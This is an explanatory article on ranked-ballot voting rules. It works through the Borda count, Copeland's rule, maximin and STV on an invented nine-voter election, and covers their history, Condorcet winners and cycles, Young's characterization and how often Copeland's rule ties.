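# Borda, Copeland, maximin and the single transferable vote: how four rules for ranked ballots pick different winners

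## Ranked ballots, head-to-head counts and an election with four winners

In a ranked election, each voter lists the candidates in order of preference, and a counting rule uses those rankings to pick a winner. With two candidates, the obvious rule is to elect the one more voters prefer. With three or more, there are several sensible ways of counting, and they can elect different people from the same ballots. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, took shape in the eighteenth century around two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces majority voting between pairs of candidates to Ramon Llull in the Middle Ages, and a variant of Borda's point system to Nicolas Cusanus in the fifteenth century.

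Four classic rules choose a winner from ranked ballots. The Borda count gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, with each place worth one point more than the place below it, and elects the candidate with the highest total. Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. Maximin compares each candidate's worst head-to-head result and elects the candidate whose worst result is best. The single transferable vote (STV), when used to fill one seat, removes the candidate with the fewest first places in each round and transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each. This one-seat form is often called instant-runoff or ranked-choice voting.

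### Ballots and head-to-head counts

A complete ballot ranks every candidate, with no ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a ranking by three conditions: any two candidates are ranked in some order, no candidate is ranked above itself, and a voter who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. ABC means the ballot with A first, B second and C third. There are six possible complete ballots with three candidates and 120 with five. Ranking a long list is hard work, so some voters submit a truncated ballot, which ranks only some of the candidates. The definitions are simplest when every ballot is complete.

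An election's profile is the collection of ballots cast and, strictly, a record of who cast each one. Zwicker (2016), in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, uses a separate term, "voting situation", for the tally of how many voters cast each ranking. All four rules treat voters alike, so the tally is enough to determine their results.

A ranked ballot records the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength. A voter who loves A and can barely tell B from C may cast the same ABC ballot as one who likes A and B almost equally and dreads C. Voters who know the rule may also rank candidates insincerely to get a result they prefer. Comparing rules on one fixed profile leaves out this strategic voting, so it shows what each rule does with given ballots, which may differ from what would happen if a town switched rules and its voters adapted.

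From a profile one can read off the result of every two-way contest without holding any further vote. For candidates x and y, the pairwise support N(x,y), to use the notation of Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2012), in *Combining Voting Rules Together*, is the number of voters who rank x above y. The margin of x over y is the difference between the two sides:

margin of x over y = N(x,y) − N(y,x)

A positive margin means that x beats y head to head. If all n voters rank everyone, each of them sides with either x or y, so N(x,y) and N(y,x) add up to n and the margin equals 2N(x,y) − n. Support and margin then carry the same information, and *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) points out that one can compute maximin from either. (With truncated ballots the two numbers can come apart, because a voter may rank neither x nor y.)

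Since 2N(x,y) in the formula is always even, every margin is odd when n is odd and even when n is even. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) use this fact throughout *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*. A head-to-head tie is a margin of zero, so an odd number of voters with complete ballots cannot produce one.

### Condorcet winners, Condorcet losers and majority cycles

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. A Condorcet loser loses to every other candidate. An election has at most one of each, because two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other. Some writers also count a candidate who ties some contests but loses none as a Condorcet winner, but the two definitions agree when the number of voters is odd and all ballots are complete.

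An election may have neither. Condorcet published this discovery in 1785, and the usual illustration, simpler than Condorcet's own, needs only three voters, who cast the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB:

| Contest | Voters for the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | ABC, CAB | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | ABC, BCA | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | BCA, CAB | C wins 2–1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which is called a majority cycle. Whichever candidate wins, two out of three voters would prefer the same other candidate.

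This looks like a contradiction, since each voter's own ranking is consistent. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, largely explains it by looking at who makes up each majority. A different pair of voters prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no voter belongs to all three pairs. The cycle therefore comes from three overlapping groups that each win one contest, rather than from a single majority with circular opinions.

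The loop does not require perfectly balanced ballots either. Adding a second ABC voter and a second CAB voter gives a five-voter example that Brandt and colleagues use, which still has the loop. A now beats B by 4–1, while B beats C and C beats A by only 3–2, so the margins are 3, 1 and 1.

Two of Miller's examples add a fourth candidate, D, to the three-voter cycle. With D in second place on every ballot, the ballots are ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. D beats each of the others by 2–1 and is the Condorcet winner, although no voter ranks D first. With D in third place instead, the ballots are ABDC, BCDA and CADB. D then loses every contest by 2–1 and is the Condorcet loser, although no voter ranks D last. The cycle among A, B and C is the same in both cases, but only the second election has no Condorcet winner.

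### What a voting rule is

A voting rule is a function that returns a winning candidate for every possible profile, or several candidates if they tie. Different procedures can compute the same rule. For example, one can find a candidate's Borda score by adding up points for places on the ballots or by adding up head-to-head votes. Both procedures give the same result on every profile of complete ballots, so they define the same rule.

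A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must sometimes allow ties, as the three-voter cycle shows. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A on every ballot turns ABC into BCA, BCA into CAB, and CAB into ABC. This leaves the same three ballots as before, so the rule must return the same winners before and after the renaming. If A wins, so does B; if B wins, so does C; and if C wins, so does A. All three candidates must therefore tie.

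Zwicker gives a general version, which Hervé Moulin proved in 1983. Suppose a rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and never elects a candidate if every voter prefers the same rival. If the number of voters is divisible by any whole number from 2 up to the number of candidates, that rule must produce a tie on at least one profile. An election with nine voters and five candidates meets this condition, because 9 is divisible by 3. Real elections settle exact ties by a method outside the voting rule. Zwicker mentions a coin toss that decided a mayoral race in San Teodoro in the Philippines in 2013, and a provision of French law that favours the older candidate.

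### Nine ballots and their pairwise table

Nine voters rank five candidates, A to E. Two voters cast the same ballot. The last column shows which of A and B ranks higher.

| Voters | Ballot | Higher of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ACDBE | A |
| 1 | DCBEA | B |
| 2 | BAECD | B |
| 1 | ADCBE | A |
| 1 | BECAD | B |
| 1 | DECBA | B |
| 1 | DACBE | A |
| 1 | ECBAD | B |

Counting down that column gives one cell of the pairwise table. The voters with ACDBE, ADCBE and DACBE put A above B, so N(A,B) = 3. The other six put B above A, so N(B,A) = 6. B therefore beats A by a margin of 6 − 3 = 3. The distance between the two candidates on a ballot doesn't affect the count. BAECD, where they are adjacent, adds as much to N(B,A) as DCBEA, where E comes between them.

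Five candidates make ten pairs, and repeating the count for each pair fills the table. Each cell holds the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate.

| N(row, column) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| **B** | 6 | – | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **C** | 4 | 6 | – | 5 | 4 |
| **D** | 3 | 5 | 4 | – | 5 |
| **E** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | – |

A number of 5 or more is a win for the row candidate. Each pair of cells that mirror each other across the diagonal adds up to nine, which provides a check on the arithmetic.

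Every candidate loses at least one head-to-head contest, so there is no Condorcet winner. A loses to B, B loses to C and D, C loses to A and E, D loses to A and C, and E beats only C. Because E beats C, there is no Condorcet loser either. One cycle includes all five candidates: A beats E, E beats C, C beats D, D beats B, and B beats A.

On these nine ballots, Copeland's rule elects A, the Borda count elects B, maximin elects C, and STV elects D. No ties occur, so tie-breaking does not cause the disagreement.

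The ballots in this example are invented, and they have no Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule and maximin both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so four different winners are possible only when there is none. In an older classroom example, from the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections*, 55 voters rank five candidates and five procedures give five winners: most first places, a run-off between the top two, elimination one at a time (STV), the Borda count, and the search for a Condorcet winner. That election does have a Condorcet winner, so Copeland's rule and maximin would both elect that candidate.

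The contests in the constructed example are also close. Six of the ten end 5–4, so a single voter could reverse any one of those six by swapping two neighbouring candidates on their ballot. The electorate is small only for convenience. If a thousand people cast each of the nine ballots, every count would be a thousand times larger and all four winners would stay the same.

The pairwise table is enough to find the Borda, Copeland and maximin winners, but not the STV winner, because STV uses first places, which the table does not show. In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) distinguish rules that need only the margins, such as the Borda count, from rules that need more, such as STV. For example, if two voters cast ABC and CBA, every head-to-head contest is a 1–1 tie, and A and C have one first place each. If they cast BAC and CAB instead,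 every contest is still a 1–1 tie, but B and C have the first places. Similarly, in the nine-voter election, no ballot ranks C first, but this cannot be seen from row C of the table. Checking that D wins under STV therefore requires the ballots themselves.

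## The Borda count: adding up places on the ballot

With m candidates, the Borda count gives a candidate m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for each last place. In the nine-voter election, m is 5, so the places earn 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The table shows how often each candidate appears in each place.

| Candidate | 1st (4 points) | 2nd (3) | 3rd (2) | 4th (1) | 5th (0) | Total |
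|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | **20** |
| C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

B wins, one point ahead of C. C has no first places but comes second because seven of the nine voters rank C second or third and nobody ranks C last. D has as many first places as B but finishes fourth because four voters rank D last.

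The equal steps are an assumption, since a ranked ballot doesn't record how strongly a voter feels. Borda defended them in *On elections by ballot* by arguing that if a voter writes ABC, nothing on the ballot puts B nearer to A than to C, so there is no reason to count the gap between A and B as bigger than the gap between B and C. The argument assumes we know nothing more about the voter, and someone who thinks voters care most about their top choice will want a bigger step at the top. Fox and Bruyns (2025) take that view in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* and test scales with larger steps there. They also describe the scale used in Nauru, a Pacific island country, where a first place earns 1 point, a second place ½, a third place ⅓, and so on.

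A positional scoring rule assigns a fixed number of points to each place on the ballot and adds up each candidate's points. A higher place is never worth less than a lower one. The simplest such rule is plurality, which counts only first places.

### The same totals from the pairwise table

A candidate in place i on a complete ballot has m − i candidates below it and earns m − i points. So the points a candidate gets from one ballot equal the number of rivals that voter ranks lower. Adding up candidate x's points over all ballots therefore counts every instance of a voter ranking x above a rival. Group those instances by rival instead of by voter, and each group has N(x,y) members:

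Borda score of x = the sum of N(x,y) over all rivals y

That is the sum of x's row in the pairwise table. For example, A's row is 3, 5, 6 and 5, which again adds up to 19.

Margins give the same order. With n voters, each of x's m − 1 margins equals 2N(x,y) − n, so

sum of x's margins = 2 × (Borda score of x) − n(m − 1)

Goto and Nakada (2026) call the left-hand side the centered Borda score in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*. Doubling every total and then subtracting the same number from each (9 × 4 = 36 in the example) cannot change who is ahead.

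| Candidate | Head-to-head support | Borda score | Margins | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 5 + 6 + 5 | 19 | −3 + 1 + 3 + 1 | 2 |
| B | 6 + 3 + 4 + 7 | **20** | 3 − 3 − 1 + 5 | **4** |
| C | 4 + 6 + 5 + 4 | 19 | −1 + 3 + 1 − 1 | 2 |
| D | 3 + 5 + 4 + 5 | 17 | −3 + 1 − 1 + 1 | −2 |
| E | 4 + 2 + 5 + 4 | 15 | −1 − 5 + 1 − 1 | −6 |

The second version shows where B's victory comes from. B beats A by 3, loses to C by 3 and loses to D by 1, for a net margin of −1. Its 7–2 win over E, the weakest candidate by this count, is the largest margin in the table and raises B's net margin to +4. A beats E only 5–4, and C loses to E. B wins the election because it does much better against E than the other candidates do, and if E withdrew, C would lead.

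The size of B's win over E affects the Borda result. Suppose the voter with ballot ADCBE swaps the last two candidates. B still beats E, now by 6–3, so a rule that counts only who won each contest would give the same result as before. But B's Borda score falls to 19, level with A and C.

### Cusanus and Borda

Nicholas of Cusa, or Cusanus, wrote the first known proposal for the rule in 1433–34, while he was a lawyer at the Council of Basel. It was a method for choosing an emperor. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim translate the passage in *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto, eds., 2008). Under the proposal, a notary writes each candidate's name on a separate slip of paper, together with the numbers from 1 up to the number of candidates, and every elector receives a full set. According to McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*,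 a last place earns 1 point and a first place earns as many points as there are candidates. Voting is secret because Cusanus wanted to stop electors from trading their votes in corrupt pacts.

Borda presented the same idea to the French Academy of Sciences in June 1770, and it appeared in print in 1784. He was arguing against plurality voting, and he imagined 21 voters and three candidates, with one ballot ABC, seven ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. A has the most first places, with 8 against 7 for B and 6 for C. But the other 13 voters all put A last, so A loses to both rivals by 13–8. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third.

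On Borda's own scale of 3, 2 and 1 points, A gets 37, B 42 and C 47. He then proved that adding up each candidate's votes from separate two-way elections gives the same order, here with totals of 16, 21 and 26. Barnett points out in *The French Connection* that the two sets of totals always differ by the number of voters, here 21. They differ because Borda's scale gives a last place 1 point instead of 0. With complete ballots, as Borda noted, any starting value and any equal step between places give the same order.

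Borda recommended ranked ballots over separate elections between each pair of candidates only for convenience, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of candidates. The Academy then used his method for a time to elect its officers, according to *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (De Grazia, 1953).

### What the sum guarantees

With m candidates, the points on each ballot add up to 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2. The candidates' average score from n ballots is therefore n(m − 1)/2, which is 18 in the nine-voter election.

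A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests. Its row therefore adds up to more than n(m − 1)/2, the average Borda score, so a Condorcet winner always scores above average. Brandt and colleagues make the same argument using margins. A Condorcet winner's margins are all positive, so their sum is above the average of zero. But another candidate can score even higher, so the Borda count may not elect the Condorcet winner.

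Similar reasoning gives a stronger result for a Condorcet loser, which can never win under the Borda count or even tie for the win. It gets fewer than n/2 votes in every contest, so its score is below average, and at least one candidate must score at least the average. In Borda's example, A scores 16 on the scale that gives 0 points for last place, while the average is 21.

The average can also be used to rule candidates out. In the nine-voter election, D and E score below the average of 18, so neither could have been a Condorcet winner, and we can tell this without checking any individual contest. Nanson's rule, proposed in the 1880s, removes everyone who scores at or below the average, recounts the ballots among those left, and repeats. A Condorcet winner survives every round. On the nine ballots, the first round removes D and E. The recount gives A 8, B 9 and C 10, with an average of 9,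 so only C remains. Goto and Nakada mention that the University of Melbourne and the town of Marquette, Michigan, have used rules of this kind. Marquette abandoned its version in 1933, partly because the count was so complicated.

Borda asked a further question: how many first places does a candidate need to be certain of winning his count? Suppose A has y first places out of n. The worst case for A is that everyone else ranks A last and ranks the same rival B first, while A's own supporters all rank B second. A then has y(m − 1) points and B has (n − y)(m − 1) + y(m − 2). A is ahead only if

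y > n(m − 1)/m

To be certain of winning a Borda count, a candidate needs more than half of the first places when there are two candidates, more than two-thirds when there are three, and more than three-quarters when there are four. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, the candidate needs every first place. Borda remarked that this need for unanimity might justify the practice of a northern nation, meaning Poland, in electing its king. The threshold is high enough that a candidate whom 60 per cent of voters rank first can lose a three-way contest, and supporters of majority rule hold this against the Borda count.

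### Why the steps have to be equal

The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser. Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein proved in 1976 that every other positional scoring rule does so on some profile, including the many that look like reasonable compromises between plurality and Borda. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) starts from this theorem.

Three candidates are enough to see why. Give a first place 1 point, a last place 0 and a second place s points, with s somewhere between 0 and 1. Plurality has s = 0 and Borda has s = ½. (Nauru's points, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, come to s = ¼.)

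Suppose first that s is greater than ½. On a pair of ballots BAC and CAB, A ties head to head with both B and C. B and C earn 1 point each, while A earns 2s, which is more than 1, so each such pair adds to A's lead in points. With enough pairs, the lead is bigger than one point. If a single BCA ballot is then added, A loses both head-to-head contests by one vote but still has the highest score. When s = 0.6, six pairs are enough. With the BCA ballot, that makes 13 ballots, on which A has 7.2 points, B has 7 and C has 6.6.

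If s is less than ½, we can use ballots that rank A either first or last. The four ballots ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA again leave A tied head-to-head with both rivals. A earns 2 points and the others earn 1 + 2s each, which is less than 2. For plurality, two sets of these four ballots plus one more BCA are enough. A then has 4 first places to B's 3 and C's 2, but loses to each of them 5–4 head-to-head.

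Neither construction works when s = ½, because three candidates who tie head to head also earn equal points. For any other s, some number of ballots is enough to build the lead, though that number grows as s gets closer to ½. Doi and Nakamura extend the argument to more candidates step by step, by inserting new candidates into elections with fewer.

On average, scoring rules near Borda are less likely to elect a Condorcet loser than rules far from it. Doi and Nakamura cite a calculation for three candidates and 101 voters in which plurality elects an existing Condorcet loser 4.7 per cent of the time, and the rule with s = 0.4 only 0.1 per cent. But their own theorem shows that this advantage doesn't hold in every individual election. They say that one rule dominates another if it elects a Condorcet loser only on profiles where the other does too, and on fewer of them. Borda dominates every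 other scoring rule because it never elects a Condorcet loser, but none of the other scoring rules dominates another.

The two small elections above show this for plurality and the rule with s = 0.6. On the 13 ballots, the rule with s = 0.6 elects A, the Condorcet loser, and plurality elects B. On the nine ballots built for plurality, plurality elects A, again the Condorcet loser, while the rule with s = 0.6 elects B with 5.4 points, against 5 for C and 4 for A. Moving from plurality towards Borda makes it rarer for a Condorcet loser to win, but one can then win in some elections where it would have lost under plurality.

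### Young's four conditions

Fishburn and Gehrlein compared Borda only with other scoring rules. In 1974 Peyton Young had gone further and characterized it among all rules that turn ranked ballots into a set of winners. He did this with four conditions:

- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all candidates alike.
- **Consistency:** suppose two separate groups vote and at least one candidate wins in both. When the groups pool their ballots, the winners are exactly the candidates who won in both.
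- **Faithfulness:** if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- **Cancellation:** if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the candidates tie.

The Borda count meets all four conditions. It is consistent because scores from two groups of voters add up, so a candidate with the top score in each group has the top score overall. If every contest is a tie, every row of the pairwise table has the same sum, so all the candidates tie. Surprisingly, no other rule meets all four conditions, and most of the reasoning takes little algebra.

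Two groups of voters, P and Q, produce the same margins. A third group, R, has the same ballots as P but with the rankings reversed. P and R together tie every contest, and so do Q and R, so by cancellation each of these pairs elects every candidate. When all three groups are pooled, consistency implies that adding Q and R to P leaves P's winners unchanged, and that adding P and R to Q leaves Q's winners unchanged. P and Q must therefore elect the same candidates, which means the rule can depend only on the margins.

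The next step shows that majority cycles don't affect who wins. Suppose the only non-zero margins in a profile are equal and form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neutrality means that A, B and C either all win or all lose, and the same is true of the candidates outside the loop. Swapping A and B on every ballot reverses the loop, and by neutrality the same set of candidates wins. But pooling the original ballots with the swapped ones makes every contest a tie, so everyone wins. By consistency, everyone must have won in the loop alone. Adding such a loop to any other electorate then leaves its winners unchanged.

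If two electorates give every candidate the same sum of margins, their margins differ only by a collection of such loops. So only these sums, the Borda scores, can affect the result. *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2024) shows that only three rules satisfy neutrality, consistency and cancellation: electing the candidates with the highest Borda score, electing those with the lowest, and always declaring everyone a winner. Faithfulness rules out the last two.

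How strongly this supports the Borda count depends on the conditions. Plurality and STV fail cancellation. On the ballots ABC and CBA, every pairwise contest ties, yet both rules leave B out of the winners. Copeland's rule and maximin satisfy neutrality, faithfulness and cancellation, so by Young's theorem they must fail consistency, as does every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The second step of the argument treats a majority cycle as containing no information, so anyone who thinks a majority preference should count for something even inside a cycle has a reason to doubt consistency, although the condition sounds attractive.

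### Ballots that rank only some of the candidates

A truncated ballot ranks only some of the candidates. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) treats the missing candidates as tied behind all the ranked ones, which is the usual reading. There are three common ways to assign points under this reading. Suppose the voter ranks k of the m candidates, where k < m.

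- **Untreated:** the ranked candidates get their usual m − 1, m − 2 and so on, and the others get nothing. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses this version under the name "pessimistic model".
- **Averaged:** the ranked candidates get their usual points, and the others share what is left equally. Each of them receives (m − k − 1)/2.
- **Modified:** the last ranked candidate gets 1 point, the one above gets 2, and so on up to k for first place. The others get nothing.

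Different ways of scoring incomplete ballots can produce different winners from the same ballots. Suppose 16 voters choose among candidates A, B and C. Seven rank only A, four rank only B, and five rank all three in the order C, B, A.

| Method | Points from a ballot that names only A | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | A 2, B 0, C 0 | 14 | 13 | 10 | A |
| Averaged | A 2, B ½, C ½ | 16 | 16½ | 15½ | B |
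| Modified | A 1, B 0, C 0 | 7 | 9 | 10 | C |

All three methods score the five complete ballots the same way, but a ballot with only one name on it puts that candidate 2 points, 1½ points or 1 point ahead of the rest, depending on the method. A does best with the 2-point lead because A depends entirely on such ballots, while C, who is named on none of them, wins when the lead is 1 point.

With truncated ballots, adding up pairwise support and adding up pairwise margins can lead to different orders. The untreated count adds up support, because an unranked candidate is above nobody. In the example's pairwise table, A has 7 votes against B and 7 against C, for a total of 14, ahead of B with 13 and C with 10. The averaged count follows the sum of margins instead, which puts B first. B beats A by 9–7 and loses to C by 5–4, for a sum of 1, while A's margins sum to 0 and C's to −1. Bubboloni and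 Gori show that Young's conditions lead to the averaged count when voters may truncate their ballots, so it has the best claim to be the Borda count extended to such ballots.

The choice of scale also matters when voters leave candidates unranked. Fox and Bruyns use Borda's original points, from m down to 1, and in the untreated version they give unranked candidates 0. If you leave only your last choice off the ballot, that candidate gets 0 points instead of the 1 they would get if you ranked them last. On the scale from m − 1 to 0, they get 0 either way.

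The methods also give voters different incentives to fill in the whole ballot. If a voter ranks three out of five candidates, the candidates receive a total of 9 points from that ballot in the untreated version, 10 in the averaged version and 6 in the modified one, compared with 10 from a complete ballot. Under the untreated count, a voter helps a favourite most by naming nobody else, and if enough voters do that, the election turns into plurality. Under the modified count, by contrast, a voter who knows only a few of the candidates must either rank strangers or give the favourite fewer points. Fox and Bruyns consider it unrealistic to expect voters to rank everyone on a long ballot. More than a tenth of the 421 American ranked-choice elections they studied had over eight candidates, and they cite a 2021 mayoral race with 66.

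They prefer the averaged version, which they credit to the philosopher Michael Dummett. It gives every ballot the same total, and a voter who stops early moves points from some unranked candidates to others. This weakens the incentive to name only one candidate but doesn't remove it, because stopping early may still take points from the favourite's main rival.

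## Copeland's rule: counting head-to-head wins

Copeland's rule treats an election as a round-robin tournament. Every candidate meets every other candidate once, and the ballots decide each contest. A win is worth 1 point, a tie ½ and a loss nothing:

Copeland score of x = wins of x + ½ × ties of x

The candidate with the highest score wins. The nine-voter election has no tied contests, so each candidate's score is just the number of wins.

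| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Copeland score | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, D, E | B | **3** | **2** |
| B | A, E | C, D | 2 | 0 |
| C | B, D | A, E | 2 | 0 |
| D | B, E | A, C | 2 | 0 |
| E | C | A, B, D | 1 | −2 |

Some writers subtract losses from wins instead. The order stays the same, because each candidate has m − 1 contests, and the losses are whatever remains after the wins and ties:

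wins − losses = 2 × wins + ties − (m − 1) = 2 × (Copeland score) − (m − 1)

The Borda count adds up a candidate's margins, while this version of Copeland's rule first turns every positive margin into 1 and every negative margin into −1, and then adds. B's 7–2 win over E adds 5 to B's sum of margins, and this made B the Borda winner. Under Copeland's rule, that win counts the same as A's 5–4 win over E, and a 9–0 win would count no more.

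A Condorcet winner scores m − 1, and no other candidate can reach that score because each has lost to the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet loser scores 0 and can never win, because the average score is (m − 1)/2.

### What a tied contest is worth

Half a point for a tie is a convention. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, replace it with a parameter α, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

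score of x = wins of x + α × ties of x

Copeland's rule usually has α = ½, though some authors use the name "Copeland" for α = 0. A football league that gives three points for a win and one for a draw has α = ⅓. α can matter only when a contest is tied, which requires an even number of voters or some truncated ballots.

Suppose four voters cast the ballots BACD, BACD, CDBA and ACDB. B beats A 3–1, A beats C and D 3–1, and C beats D 4–0. B ties 2–2 with both C and D.

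| Candidate | Wins | Ties | Losses | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | **2** | **2** | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | **2** | **3** |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

A wins if ties are worth nothing, B wins if they are worth a full point, and the two are level at half a point. At α = 0 the rule elects the candidate with the most wins. At α = 1 it elects the candidate with the fewest losses, because wins plus ties equal m − 1 minus losses. So a candidate who loses to nobody, like B here, always comes first or joint first at α = 1, but may not when α is smaller. The value of α can change the result with only three candidates, as a case in the comparison by Brandt and colleagues shows. If A beats B and C ties with both, A wins alone at α = ½ but shares the win with C at α = 1.

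The choice of α also affects how hard the rule is to rig. Faliszewski and colleagues consider an organiser who may add any number of candidates from a given pool to make a favourite win. For α = 0 and α = 1, they found an efficient method for determining whether this is possible. For every value in between, they proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large election.

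### Llull and Copeland

Ramon Llull, a Catalan mystic and philosopher, described the rule centuries before it was named after Copeland, in *Artifitium electionis personarum*, a short Latin text on electing prelates. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) published the text for the first time in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* and think Llull wrote it before 1283. In Llull's example, 16 members of a church chapter are both the voters and the candidates, which makes 120 pairs. The two members of a pair leave the hall, the others state on oath which is worthier, and someone puts a dot by the winner's letter on a chart. If the votes are equal, both candidates get a dot, so Llull's rule has α = 1. The person with the most dots wins. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that the election would have taken 10 to 20 hours, at 5 to 10 minutes per pair.

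Llull's better-known treatise of 1299, which is sometimes given as the origin of the rule, describes a different one. Two candidates stand up, the loser sits down, and the next candidate challenges the winner, until every candidate has stood. With 16 candidates, this takes 15 contests instead of 120. It still elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but otherwise the result can depend on the order in which candidates stand, and late entrants have an advantage. In the nine-voter election, if the candidates stand up in alphabetical order, B beats A, C beats B, C beats D, and E beats C, so E wins the election with a single victory despite having the lowest Copeland score.

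In a 1951 seminar paper called "A reasonable social welfare function", Arthur Copeland, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, proposed counting head-to-head wins. According to Faliszewski and colleagues, most later authors interpret his rule as giving half a point for a tie.

### Why the rule so often ties

With m candidates and no tied contests, a Copeland score is a whole number from 0 to m − 1, so only m scores are possible. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate wins one contest and loses one, so all three score 1, whatever the margins.

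Four candidates have six head-to-head contests between them, so there are six wins in total. If there is no Condorcet winner, nobody has three wins. If one candidate led alone with two, the other three would have at most one each, making at most five wins in total. A sole winner is therefore impossible, and the scores must be either 2, 2, 1, 1 or 2, 2, 2, 0.

If no contest is tied and there is no Condorcet winner, Copeland's rule can produce a sole winner only when there are at least five candidates. Five candidates share ten wins, and without a Condorcet winner nobody has more than three. If one candidate leads alone with three, the other four share seven wins and have at most two each, so their scores must be 2, 2, 2 and 1. The scores in the nine-voter election, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, are therefore the only ones possible for a sole winner with five candidates under these conditions.

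These ties don't go away as the electorate grows. One more vote usually breaks a tie between two Borda totals, but a tie in Copeland scores lasts until the result of some head-to-head contest changes. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) compares the rules under impartial culture, a random model in which each voter draws one of the possible rankings with equal probability. As the number of voters n grows, the chance of a tie shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under the Borda count, maximin or STV, but levels off above zero under Copeland's rule.

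*Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) uses simulations to estimate how often Copeland's rule ties when there is no Condorcet winner. For each number of candidates from 3 to 10, the simulations generated 10,000 such elections with 75 voters, using random ratings of the candidates. Copeland's rule tied in every election with three or four candidates, where a tie was unavoidable. It tied in 8,656 of the elections with five candidates and 5,041 of those with ten.

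Ties look much rarer in data from real voters, because many real elections have a Condorcet winner, and Copeland's rule cannot tie when there is one. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* also covers PrefLib, a public library of preference data, where Copeland's rule tied on 2.6 per cent of profiles, compared with 1.6 per cent for the Borda count, 6.8 per cent for maximin and 7.5 per cent for STV. These figures are weak evidence about public elections, since some PrefLib profiles have fewer voters than candidates.

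### Breaking the ties

Llull had the tied candidates leave the hall while the others voted again, and if the tie remained, they drew lots. With ranked ballots, one can instead look up the head-to-head contests among the tied candidates. This breaks the tie when four candidates score 2, 2, 1, 1, since one of the two leaders beat the other, but not when they score 2, 2, 2, 0, because the three leaders form a cycle.

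Another option is to fix the tie-breaker in advance. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, describes two standard tie-breakers, a set order of candidates and the ranking of one designated voter. Both always produce a winner, but the first favours some candidates over others and the second gives one voter extra power.

The remaining tie-breakers take the size of the wins into account. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin suggested using Borda scores. For general elections like Alaska's, in which an earlier round has narrowed the field to four, Wesley Holliday has proposed electing the tied candidate with the smallest head-to-head loss. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four* (2025) gives a list of conditions that only this method satisfies. The method suits four candidates well because, if there is no Condorcet winner and no contest is tied, each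 of the leaders has lost exactly once, which leaves only one loss per candidate to compare.

Neither of these two tie-breakers always finds a single winner. Suppose four voters cast ABC, three cast BCA and two cast CAB. A beats B 6–3, B beats C 7–2, and C beats A 5–4, so all three have a Copeland score of 1. The Borda scores are 10, 10 and 7, which leaves A and B tied. Comparing losses elects A, who lost by only one vote. In the earlier five-voter cycle, with two ABC ballots, one BCA and two CAB, A and C both lost 3–2, so comparing losses leaves them tied, while the Borda scores of 6, 4 and 5 elect A.

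*Minimax is the best electoral system after all* argues that the ties are a fatal problem, because any tie-breaker would be needed so often that it would amount to a different voting system. That is plainly true for three candidates. If they form a cycle without tied contests, Copeland's rule eliminates nobody and the tie-breaker alone decides the winner. With more candidates, the rule at least narrows the field first. No tie-breaker is needed when there is a Condorcet winner, so how much the objection matters depends on how often elections lack one.

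### At most one candidate in between

If the Copeland winner loses to some rival, that rival's supporters will object that a majority preferred their candidate. If no contests are tied, the winner's supporters can always reply that the winner beat someone who beat that rival.

To prove this, let x be a Copeland winner and y a candidate who beats x. If there were no intermediate candidate, y would beat everyone x beats. Since y also beats x, y would have at least one more win than x, so x would not have the highest score.

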